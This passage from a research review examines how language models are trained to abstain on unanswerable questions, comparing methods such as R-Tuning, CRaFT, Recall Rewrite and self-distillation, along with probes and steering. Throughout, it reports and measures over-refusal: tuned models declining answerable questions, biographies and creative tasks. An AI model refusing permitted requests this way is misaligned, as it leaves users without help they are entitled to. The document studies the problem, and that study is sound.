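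Llama-3 abstained less on ARC than on MMLU, on both known and unknown questions, which is the opposite of blanket refusal. Its selectivity fell, but *d′* dropped only from 1.3–1.5 to 1.0–1.3, so the model mostly became less cautious. Transfer here is good, but the shift from MMLU to ARC is mild, since the two have the same format and MMLU already includes many science subjects.

Results are much worse on open-ended questions. The same two teams trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions (NQ). The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was fully fine-tuned in the CRaFT experiments and trained with LoRA in the GRAIT ones. The last column is the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which is 0 for a model that abstains at random.

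| Llama-3-8B on NQ | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Untuned, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 31.1 | 38.6 | 30.3 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.0 | 48.5 | 30.5 | −11.7 |
| Correctness labels, full fine-tuning | 17.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 | −0.1 |
| CRaFT, full fine-tuning | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 0.4 |
| R-Tuning, LoRA | 25.1 | 74.9 | 0 | −25.6 |
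| CRaFT, LoRA | 27.0 | 57.6 | 15.4 | −12.0 |
| GRAIT, LoRA | 21.9 | 38.8 | 39.3 | −4.4 |

Every tuned model did worse than the untuned model given one extra sentence in its prompt. With full fine-tuning, the model trained on correctness labels lost 57% of the original right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, the pattern that indiscriminate refusal would produce. With LoRA, a model trained on the same kind of labels answered every question. The method used to update the weights can therefore affect whether failed transfer produces too much abstention or none.

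Another explanation for the apparent blanket refusal, however, is that fine-tuning itself damaged the model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no expressions of ignorance in the data, nearly halved the number of right answers on NQ. Compared with that model, CRaFT with full fine-tuning gave 43% fewer wrong answers but only 10% fewer right ones, so it still abstained fairly selectively. The comparison is rough, because 30.5% of the ordinarily tuned model's outputs were neither right nor wrong, which is odd for a model trained without abstentions. The cause makes little difference to a user, because CRaFT with full fine-tuning answered fewer questions than the untuned model did with the prompt alone (46.5% against about 70%) and got a smaller share of those right (41% against 45%).

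Llama-2 did somewhat better with full fine-tuning, scoring 4.7 with correctness labels and 6.5 with CRaFT, compared with 4.8 for the prompt. Zhu and colleagues say that the training paradigm limited CRaFT's improvement on NQ.

*Purging the Gray Zone* repeats this comparison with a newer model and two more datasets. An and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on NQ, SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and SimpleQA. They report F1 scores but no over-abstention rates. The table gives their combined reliability score. "Probe filter" is their own method with the probe reading the end of the question. "Prompt only" is the untuned model with six worked examples, three of which end in "I don't know".

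| Model and method | TriviaQA (training data) | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama3-8B, probe filter | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe filter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

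On Qwen3-8B, training beat the prompt by 12 to 14 points on TriviaQA but by no more than about 2 points on any other dataset. R-Tuning was slightly worse than the prompt on NQ. On SciQ, Llama3 gained more than 50 points from training, but the prompted Llama3 hardly abstained at all, so almost any increase in abstention would have helped.

Llama3's scores on NQ were tied, but its behaviour changed considerably. R-Tuning raised the F1 for abstaining on unknown questions from 56.3 to 78.1 and lowered the F1 for answering known ones from 61.4 to 47.0. A model that had simply become more cautious would show the same pattern. The SimpleQA scores are even harder to interpret because Llama3 originally got only 6.8% of those questions right. A model that always abstained would have an abstention F1 of 96.5, compared with 96.1 for R-Tuning.

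Reinforcement learning has produced a more encouraging result on SimpleQA. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small reasoning models on TriviaQA, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable) and requests for longer texts. On short questions, a right answer earned a reward of 1, admitting ignorance 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. On SimpleQA, which was not used in training, MiMo-7B's wrong answers fell from 51.1% of all questions to 14.2%, while its right answers rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. For Qwen3-4B, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and right ones from 2.7% to 1.8%. MiMo did not refuse indiscriminately, but the evidence for this is fewer than a hundred right answers, and training may have made some of those answers right. Both models also began to decline requests for biographies, MiMo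 about 20% of them and Qwen about 30%.

### The finding by Feng and colleagues

Researchers who doubt the meta-skill claim often cite *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares eleven existing abstention methods with two new ones, in which other models criticise or challenge a model's answer. It tests them with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on four tasks: MMLU, multi-step factual puzzles called Knowledge Crosswords, the commonsense test HellaSwag, and identifying propaganda techniques in news articles. One of the eleven existing methods is instruction tuning much like R-Tuning's replacement variant.

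The main experiments by Feng and colleagues don't measure transfer, because each model was trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. Instruction tuning was one of the two strongest existing methods in these experiments. With it, ChatGPT correctly decided whether to abstain on 75.1% of HellaSwag questions, the best result of any method for that model. On Knowledge Crosswords, instruction tuning led to abstention on every question. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which most of the targets were abstentions because the puzzles were so hard.

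That failure is blanket refusal, and it occurs without any change of domain. On transfer, the main text says only that methods based on training "might struggle to generalize" because they depend on patterns in their training examples. The stronger claim, from the appendix that Wen and colleagues cite, is about models from 2023. The Llama-3 results on NQ are better evidence for the same conclusion.

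### A new prompt

All of these dataset tests keep some of the wording or examples that encourage abstention. For instance, An and colleagues told their models in training to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, and gave similar instructions in the test. A user who just types a question doesn't include such instructions or examples.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model still abstains when the prompt doesn't tell it to. They trained a model with an explicit instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the prompts, then removed the instruction from every test prompt. Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. With the instruction in place, their main training had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unanswerable mathematics problems from 5.5% to more than 74%.

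The drop to zero is striking because half of the training prompts looked just like the test prompts. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. If the model never said "I don't know" without being told that it could, it never earned the reward for doing so. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because its targets include abstentions whether or not the model would have produced them, so the result may not apply to R-Tuning and its successors. Wang and colleagues also describe the result in only a short paragraph, without naming the model or the test set. They recommend that developers keep the instruction in the system prompt.

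### Questions with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. A model trained on questions without documents has learned when its own memory fails, but the documents may contain the answer or fill the prompt with irrelevant text.

Abstention seems to carry over reasonably well when the model is given passages that contain the answer. An and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained models on questions with such passages and counted a question as unknown if the untuned model still got it wrong. R-Tuning removed 59% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, compared with 38% and 18% for the untuned model with an abstention prompt. When the researchers added related passages without the answer, R-Tuning removed 58% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. The version of their own method that reads the end of the model's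 answer removed 64% and 16%.

Giving a model only irrelevant documents is a harder test. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts; in the version shown here, all of them were irrelevant. The training target was the right answer if the model knew it without documents, and a statement that it didn't know otherwise. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B on factual questions, first with no documents and then with ten irrelevant ones. Their published "refusal recall" also counts wrong answers to known questions as missed refusals, so the abstention rates below are recalculated from their other figures.

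| Qwen-2.5-7B | Abstention / over-abstention, no documents (%) | Abstention / over-abstention, ten irrelevant documents (%) | Selectivity with irrelevant documents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5 / 0 | 37 / 36 | 2 |
| R-Tuning | 28 / 11 | 76 / 68 | 8 |
| In-context fine-tuning | 17 / 4 | 58 / 27 | 31 |

When given irrelevant documents, even the untuned model declined about a third of the questions, whether or not it knew the answer. R-Tuning roughly doubled the refusal rates for both known and unknown questions. This is one of the clearest cases of blanket refusal in this literature, and it resembles Trust-Align's result on *DeclineCraft*. The same R-Tuned model was moderately selective without documents, so testing it only that way would not have revealed the problem.

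In-context fine-tuning reduced over-abstention to below the untuned model's rate, but its training prompts had the same form as the test prompts, so this isn't evidence of transfer. The learned abstention also carried over to prompts where it lowered accuracy. With one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones, the fine-tuned model declined 23% of the questions and had an overall accuracy of 79%, while the untuned model never abstained and answered 86% correctly. When Zhou and colleagues mixed in training examples that included a relevant document, the model abstained too little. With ten irrelevant documents, it abstained on only about 10% of unknown questions and 2% of known ones.

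### What seems to improve transfer

Training on more varied data is the most obvious remedy for poor generalization, but it has the least evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets but did not compare this with training on a single dataset, and Wang and colleagues found that varying the instruction did not help. A useful experiment would hold the number of training examples fixed, increase the number of datasets they come from, and test each model on the same unseen dataset.

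The balance between known and unknown examples has a clearer effect, but mainly on how cautious the models are. An and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples with different shares of known questions. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones on all four datasets. The effect was larger on TriviaQA and SciQ than on the harder NQ and SimpleQA, so a balance that works on one dataset may not suit another.

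The choice of known questions in the training data also affects how well abstention carries over. In the GRAIT experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on MMLU with three selections of known questions and tested it on ARC. When trained with the known questions it answered most reliably, the model abstained on about 55% of unknown questions and 13% of known ones. With a random selection, the rates were 20% and 2%. These two models differed mostly in how readily they abstained, since *d′* was similar, at about 1.3 and 1.1. With the known questions it answered least reliably, the model almost stopped abstaining, and *d′* fell to about 0.3. Training a model to answer questions it barely knows seems to make it worse at telling known from unknown questions in new data.

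Cleaner labels bring a small gain that carries over. On Qwen3-8B, An and colleagues' probe filter raised reliability on NQ by 2.9 points over R-Tuning, about as much as on TriviaQA. The NQ gain was larger on Qwen3-4B, from 54.5 to 60.2, but there was none on Qwen3-1.7B. Stricter filtering can lower reliability because it leaves fewer examples. When the researchers kept only the 6% of questions farthest from the probe's boundary instead of the best 25%, Qwen3-8B's score on NQ fell from 61.6 to 52.6, below the 59.8 that the untuned model reached with a prompt.

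## Does abstention trained on one kind of unanswerable question carry over to other kinds?

Training models to abstain on questions about unknown facts also makes them abstain more on questions with false premises or invented names, but most of the increase looks like general caution. Abstention trained on questions with missing details carries over well to new subjects, though the clearest tests used only questions of that same kind. Few studies train on one kind of unanswerable question and test on another while including answerable questions for comparison.

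A new kind of unanswerable question is a harder test than a new subject because each kind requires a different check. A model that had learned only to detect when its memory holds no answer would have no basis for abstaining on the earlier questions about Orwell and the dog's prednisone.

A model can abstain in the same words for different reasons, and most tests accept any form of abstention. A model that responds "I don't know" to the Orwell question therefore gets credit even if it missed the mistake. Some newer work also checks the reason. The test prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) has separate replies for false premises ("False premise") and missing information ("I don't know"). In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave their model a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining why the question couldn't be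 answered.

### From unknown facts to false premises and invented names

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA contains questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC's questions are about invented things such as the Leogoteo, and SelfAware contains questions with no definite answer. Every question in R-Tuning's training data has a correct answer, so none of these three kinds appears in it. The table gives the range across the three model sizes.

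| Abstention rate (%) | FalseQA | NEC | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, padding | 87–97 | 96–99 | 91–97 |
| R-Tuning, replacement | 98–99 | about 100 | 99–100 |
| Ordinary tuning | 2–18 | 1–21 | 5–35 |
| Untuned | 9–24 | 2–7 | 17–28 |

The gap is very large, and the ordinary and untuned models abstained this rarely even though their prompts told them they could decline. But Zhang and colleagues used only unanswerable questions. They left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable ones, and the appendix gives no answerable controls for the other two sets. Without an over-abstention rate, we can't calculate selectivity.

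The nearest substitute is the replacement variant's behaviour on ordinary questions from ParaRel and MMLU, where it declined between 52% and 98% of them, depending on the model and the test. Many of those abstentions were justified, but the smallest model trained on MMLU declined almost everything and chose no better than chance. A model like that would score nearly 100% on NEC without recognising that the Leogoteo is invented. The results rule out a failure in which learned abstention disappears when the kind of question changes, as it did for Llama-3 with LoRA on a new dataset, but they can't rule out blanket refusal.

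*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) includes the missing controls. It tests several versions of Qwen3-4B on UnknownBench, which has three parts, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Two parts are FalseQA and NEC, and the third, RefuNQ, replaces random nouns in ordinary questions with made-up ones.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, edits instruction data so that the replies contain only what the base model already knows:

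1. GPT-5 mini splits each reply into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
3. GPT-5 mini rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

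The refusals added in training come from gaps in the model's knowledge, so UnknownBench tests whether abstention carries over to other kinds of unanswerable question. On all three parts of the benchmark, Recall Rewrite had the highest recall (the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on) and the lowest precision (the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions) of the six fine-tuned versions compared. Because there are equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the over-abstention rate, or the share of answerable questions the model abstains on, is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The table uses that formula to compare Recall Rewrite with ordinary tuning on the unedited data.

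| | Abstention / over-abstention, ordinary tuning (%) | Abstention / over-abstention, Recall Rewrite (%) | Change in selectivity (points) | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57 / 12 | 64 / 23 | 45 → 42 | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| NEC | 44 / 12 | 66 / 27 | 32 → 40 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| RefuNQ | 51 / 24 | 79 / 47 | 27 → 32 | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Greater caution explains most of this. On NEC, selectivity rose by 8 points with no change in *d′*, so the model just abstained more readily. On RefuNQ, *d′* rose by about 0.16, which is little more than the shift that prompts changing only caution can produce. On false premises, the model became worse at telling the two groups apart. This fits the idea of separate checks, since learning to notice gaps in memory might help with made-up nouns but not with the mice and cats. But the differences are small and could be chance variation between training runs.

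Becker and colleagues acknowledge the extra false refusals but point out that Recall Rewrite has the highest F1 score on every part, between 68.7 and 69.9. F1 is a lenient measure here, because a model that refused every question would score 66.7, with 100% recall and 50% precision. Ordinary tuning scored below 66.7 on NEC and RefuNQ.

The learned refusals also spread to requests that need few facts. The model declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were creative-writing tasks. When asked for biographies of 500 people, it refused 252 times, while a model with ordinary tuning refused 4 times. Most of the 252 refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

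This caution also depended on the other replies in the training data. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same 302 refusals and varied the share of factual claims in the other replies that were known to the base model. The tuned model refused to write 214 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. This agrees with the earlier finding that Llama-3 almost stopped abstaining when the training questions counted as known were ones it barely knew.

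### Six kinds on one benchmark

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets span the six kinds listed earlier and contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 of the datasets from a shortlist of 82 and made the other three by removing the context from maths and science questions. Llama 3.1 8B classifies each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time. Any clear expression of doubt counts as abstention, so a model can be credited with abstaining without identifying what is wrong with the question.

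No model led on every kind of unanswerable question, which suggests that abstention is not a single ability. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest averages, but o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions. More accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing context, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. Abstention averaged across the datasets hardly changed with model size from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B.

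Training models to reason, however, lowered abstention generally. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, including on maths and science, the subjects their training emphasised. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

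The problem has persisted in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, on *AbstentionBench* questions and a set of maths problems with missing numbers. Reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while instruction-tuned models showed the reverse. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning anyway.

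These results suggest that abstention depends partly on a model's general willingness to answer and partly on factors specific to each kind of question. Training on solvable problems seems to raise that general willingness across many kinds of question. But supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3 raised abstention on most kinds and sharply lowered it on questions with missing context, so a change in general willingness can't have been the only cause.

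### Training on a single unanswerable problem

If the general component is what limits a model, very little training might be enough to change it. Li and Gu (2026) tested this in *AbstentionOPSD* by training reasoning models on one maths problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given that the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes. The price of the first 16 minutes is missing.

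The method is on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with two extra sentences in its prompt, which the student never sees. They tell the teacher to answer if the given information allows and to abstain if not. "On-policy" means that training uses the student's own replies, so the student gets feedback when it is about to guess.

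At each step, the student writes 32 replies to the payphone problem. For every token in a reply, the method compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the next token, given the same text so far. Training then minimises the average divergence,

*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *s*(*v*) ln [*s*(*v*) / *t*(*v*)]

where *T* is the length of the reply, the inner sum runs over all possible next tokens *v*, and *s*(*v*) and *t*(*v*) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each. Suppose the student is about to invent a price and gives "assume" a probability of 0.8 and "unknown" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence at that token is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53. On a solvable problem the two mostly agree, so the divergence is close to zero and the model learns little.

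Li and Gu ran ten such steps on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They call the training problem unlabelled because the method uses no answer key, although someone still has to choose an unanswerable problem. They tested the models on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. Some are maths problems of the same type as the training problem, and the rest come from the maths, history and graduate-level science parts of *AbstentionBench*. For comparison, they also tried the teacher's prompt by itself, and the same training on a mix of 1,120 solvable and unsolvable problems.

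| Model and method | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Right answers on answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untuned | 53.5 | 0.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompt only | 69.6 | 0.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1,120 problems | 67.1 | 0.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one problem | 64.1 | 0.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 47.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 74.8 | 0.6 | 90.3 |
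| Qwen3-4B, 1,120 problems | 76.7 | 0.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, one problem | 86.1 | 3.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 47.8 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 78.7 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,120 problems | 79.0 | 0.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, one problem | 85.9 | 2.6 | 89.1 |

On the two larger models, the single problem raised abstention by nearly 40 points and selectivity by about 36. The gain carried over to new subjects. On the three *AbstentionBench* parts, the share of questions handled correctly rose from 63.0% to 83.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 63.9% to 84.4% for Qwen3-8B. Abstention on unanswerable science questions nearly tripled, to 72.5% and 67.5% respectively, though there were only 40 such questions.

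Performance on answerable questions fell slightly. For Qwen3-4B, wrongful abstentions rose from 0 to 11 and correct answers fell by 12, so the model was probably declining questions it could have answered. Qwen3-1.7B did worse than with the prompt alone. It handled 80.4% of all questions correctly after four steps but only 73.1% after ten. The final model wrongly declined only 0.3% of answerable questions, which doesn't fit Li and Gu's explanation that it had grown more cautious.

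### What the single problem teaches

Li and Gu then trained Qwen3-4B on other single texts to find out what mattered in the payphone problem. The most informative text was a solvable version of the same problem. It restores the missing sentence, which says that the first 16 minutes cost $0.25 each, and leaves the other words unchanged. With that sentence, the cost of the call can be calculated as $8.

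| Training text for Qwen3-4B | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Payphone problem, price missing | 86.1 | 3.2 |
| Its solvable twin | 45.8 | 0.0 |
| Solvable problem about apples | 60.9 | 0.3 |
| Solvable algebra problem | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Five puzzles without maths (average) | 76.7 | 5.4 |
| Request to answer "a general question" | 76.2 | 0.6 |

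Training on the twin gave no benefit, so neither the payphone wording nor the ten training steps can explain the gain. Puzzles without maths, such as one asking which option someone picked under an unstated rule, worked nearly as well as the payphone problem, so the subject hardly matters. Li and Gu conclude that missing information drives the effect, and they group the apple problem with the controls that failed. But the apple problem raised abstention by 14 points, over a third of the payphone problem's gain, so some of the change evidently doesn't depend on missing information in the training text.

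Training on the payphone problem might also teach a model a shortcut, which is to abstain when a question refers to something it hasn't introduced. The problem opens by referring to "that price" before mentioning any price, and many *AbstentionBench* questions have the same flaw because their makers cut everything before the final question. One science item asks for "its oscillation frequency" without saying what "its" refers to. But abstention still reached 81.4% when Li and Gu trained on a problem without this flaw, which gives Liam's age and asks for Vince's, so the shortcut can account for only a small part of the transfer.

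### A new skill or a lower threshold?

Ten training steps on one problem seem too few to teach a model to detect missing information, and Li and Gu argue that the training doesn't do this. They trained simple classifiers on the untuned model's activations to separate solvable from unsolvable problems. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.957 across layers, and 0.955 when applied to the tuned model without retraining. The activations therefore already distinguished the two kinds of problem before tuning, and tuning hardly changed this.

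The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote that something was missing or inconsistent in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but answered 135 of those anyway. For example, it noted that a problem about physical therapy gave no number of sessions, guessed one hour a week, and answered $750. After training, it noted a problem in 356 questions and answered only 16 of them. If it had still noted problems in only 316 questions, answering a smaller share of them would have produced about three quarters of the gain. The rest came from noticing more problems, or at least from writing them down more often.

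The error rates are also consistent with a shift in threshold. Qwen3-4B has a *d′* of about 2.9 both before and after training on the payphone problem. The untuned model wrongly declined none of the 340 answerable questions, which would make its *d′* infinite, so the figure before training uses a common correction that counts half an error instead of zero. Qwen3-8B's *d′* is 2.9 before training and 3.0 after. With a *d′* of 2.9, the best possible threshold gives a selectivity of 85 points, so moving the threshold alone could explain Qwen3-4B's rise from 47 to 83. These estimates are rough because they depend on only a few wrongful abstentions.

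A lower threshold for abstaining can still be very useful, provided that the untuned model already recognises the kind of unanswerable question in the test. Qwen3-4B could already tell these incomplete problems from complete ones, so it lost few right answers by abstaining more readily. Recall Rewrite also made a 4B Qwen3 model more cautious, but *d′* was only about 1 on UnknownBench, and each gain in abstention came with many more false refusals.

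Self-distillation is also limited by how well the prompted teacher recognises unanswerable questions. When Li and Gu trained on two intricate problems that the teacher rarely recognised as unanswerable, abstention stayed at about 48%. They concede that the method needs a model that already responds at least partly to an abstention prompt, and that it won't fix subtle factual errors that don't show up in the activations or the teacher's replies.

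### Which directions researchers have tested

The *AbstentionBench* questions in Li and Gu's experiment all lack context, as does the payphone problem. Their result is strong evidence that abstention transfers across subjects, but it doesn't test transfer to false premises or unknown facts. One hint of a wider effect is that, with further training, the models increasingly declined hard science questions that had answers. Li and Gu attribute this to a resemblance between gaps in knowledge and missing premises, but a shared threshold for abstaining would have the same result.

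Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use maths problems that include all the information needed but are too hard for the model. Their training ranks right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. These problems all have answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also abstain on unanswerable ones.

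| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Answerable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown facts | False premises, invented things, no definite answer | No |
| Becker and colleagues | Replies limited to known facts | False premises, invented things | Yes |
| Li and Gu | One missing detail | Missing details in maths, history and science | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues | Maths, including problems that are too hard | Competition maths | All questions have answers |
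| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Several kinds together | The same kinds | Yes |

None of these studies trained a model on false premises alone, so the table has no entry for transfer from false premises to missing details or unknown facts. In the rewriting experiments described earlier, abstention rose most on the kinds of question the researchers had used to choose which examples to rewrite. This is indirect evidence that such transfer would be incomplete.

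Researchers could test carryover more fully with CoCoNot, the dataset by Brahman and others used in the refusal-token experiments. They could train a model on one category at a time, then measure how often it fails to abstain on the other categories and how often it wrongly refuses their contrast questions. Jain and colleagues trained on all five categories together, so their model's high abstention rates on missing information and on questions with no determinate answer don't show whether training on either category improved abstention on the other.

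## What internal signals of ignorance does a model already have?

A model's activations contain signals that separate questions it can answer from those it can't, often before it produces the first word of a reply. Some of these signals exist in base models, which have only been pretrained. It is much less certain that models use the signals when they abstain.

Research on this subject involves three claims that are easy to confuse, because they often concern the same signal but need different evidence.

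| Claim | Usual test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signal can be read out | Predict from activations whether a question is known or answerable | The model may not use it |
| Pushing the signal changes behaviour | Add a direction to the activations and count abstentions | The push may be far larger than anything that occurs naturally |
| The model relies on the signal | Swap in the signal's value from another real question and see whether abstention follows | Other parts of the model may carry the same information |

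### Reading and pushing a single direction

The simplest tool for reading a signal is a linear probe, like the one An and colleagues used to clean training labels. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activation *h* at the last token of each question, then let the model answer. They computed a direction *w* in the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting the mean for questions it got wrong from the mean for questions it got right, but used it to measure activations instead of changing them. If *m* is the midpoint between the two means, the score of a new question is

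score = (*h* − *m*)·*w* / ‖*w*‖

and a high score predicts a right answer.

Probes trained on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters also worked on simple sums and on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. They failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. About 160 training questions were enough for a fairly reliable probe. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" unprompted, and these replies correlated strongly with the probe's score.

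For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the text of each question, as encoded by a separate model. One of these did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA but much worse on other datasets. On birth years, the probe's AUROC was 10 to 22 points higher than that of the best alternative. The activations therefore contain useful information beyond the question's wording. That information may not be specific to the model, since a probe could be measuring how famous a person is, which predicts whether any model knows their birth year.

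Linear probes may also miss part of the signal in reasoning models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, with GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network, which can pick up non-linear patterns, reached 0.76.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B that indicates whether a question can be answered from the passage supplied with it. They computed a candidate direction at each layer and at several token positions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the activations. Used as a probe, this direction identified most unanswerable questions, and the share it caught fell by only 7.4% on unseen datasets, compared with 30.2%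 for a logistic regression classifier.

Adding the direction at full strength, however, raised abstention to about 97% on unanswerable questions and 95% on answerable ones. Steering moves every question the same distance along the direction, so the gap between the two groups does not change. A signal that distinguishes the two groups well can therefore still make the model refuse nearly every question when used for steering.

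In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found a milder version of this in Qwen3-4B. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, invented names and harmful requests. Adding the matching direction at some middle layers raised abstention on the ambiguous questions and invented names, but also raised over-abstention. Each direction also affected the other kinds of question, which suggests that the three directions share a component.

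*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separates fake names from real ones, but steering along it barely changes whether the model abstains.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe finds whatever best separates the groups that a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into many candidate signals without any labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions *d*ⱼ and rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them,

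*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

where *b* is a constant vector and the strength *a*ⱼ is zero for nearly every direction. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty for each non-zero strength. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature, and they work out what it represents by looking at the texts on which it is active.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model knows a name. They worked mainly with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. They had the Gemma base models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of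 unknown ones. They scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups in its worst category and chose the highest-scoring ones, so a feature that worked only for films would score low.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best known-entity feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

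Ferrando and colleagues then tested these features in the chat version of the model. Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention slightly, and in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama.

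The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before chat tuning. Google's chat tuning of Gemma 2 included examples of abstention. Since features from the base model can control abstention in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat tuning reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. Refusal-aware instruction tuning might also reuse this mechanism, but their experiments didn't test this.

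The features may act through attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads in later layers retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to known names as well. The steered model may therefore abstain partly because steering disrupted its recall, and not only because it triggered a response to ignorance.

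The signal had little effect on the model's statements about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, a question like the one R-Tuning uses for answers, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction made "yes" less likely for known names.

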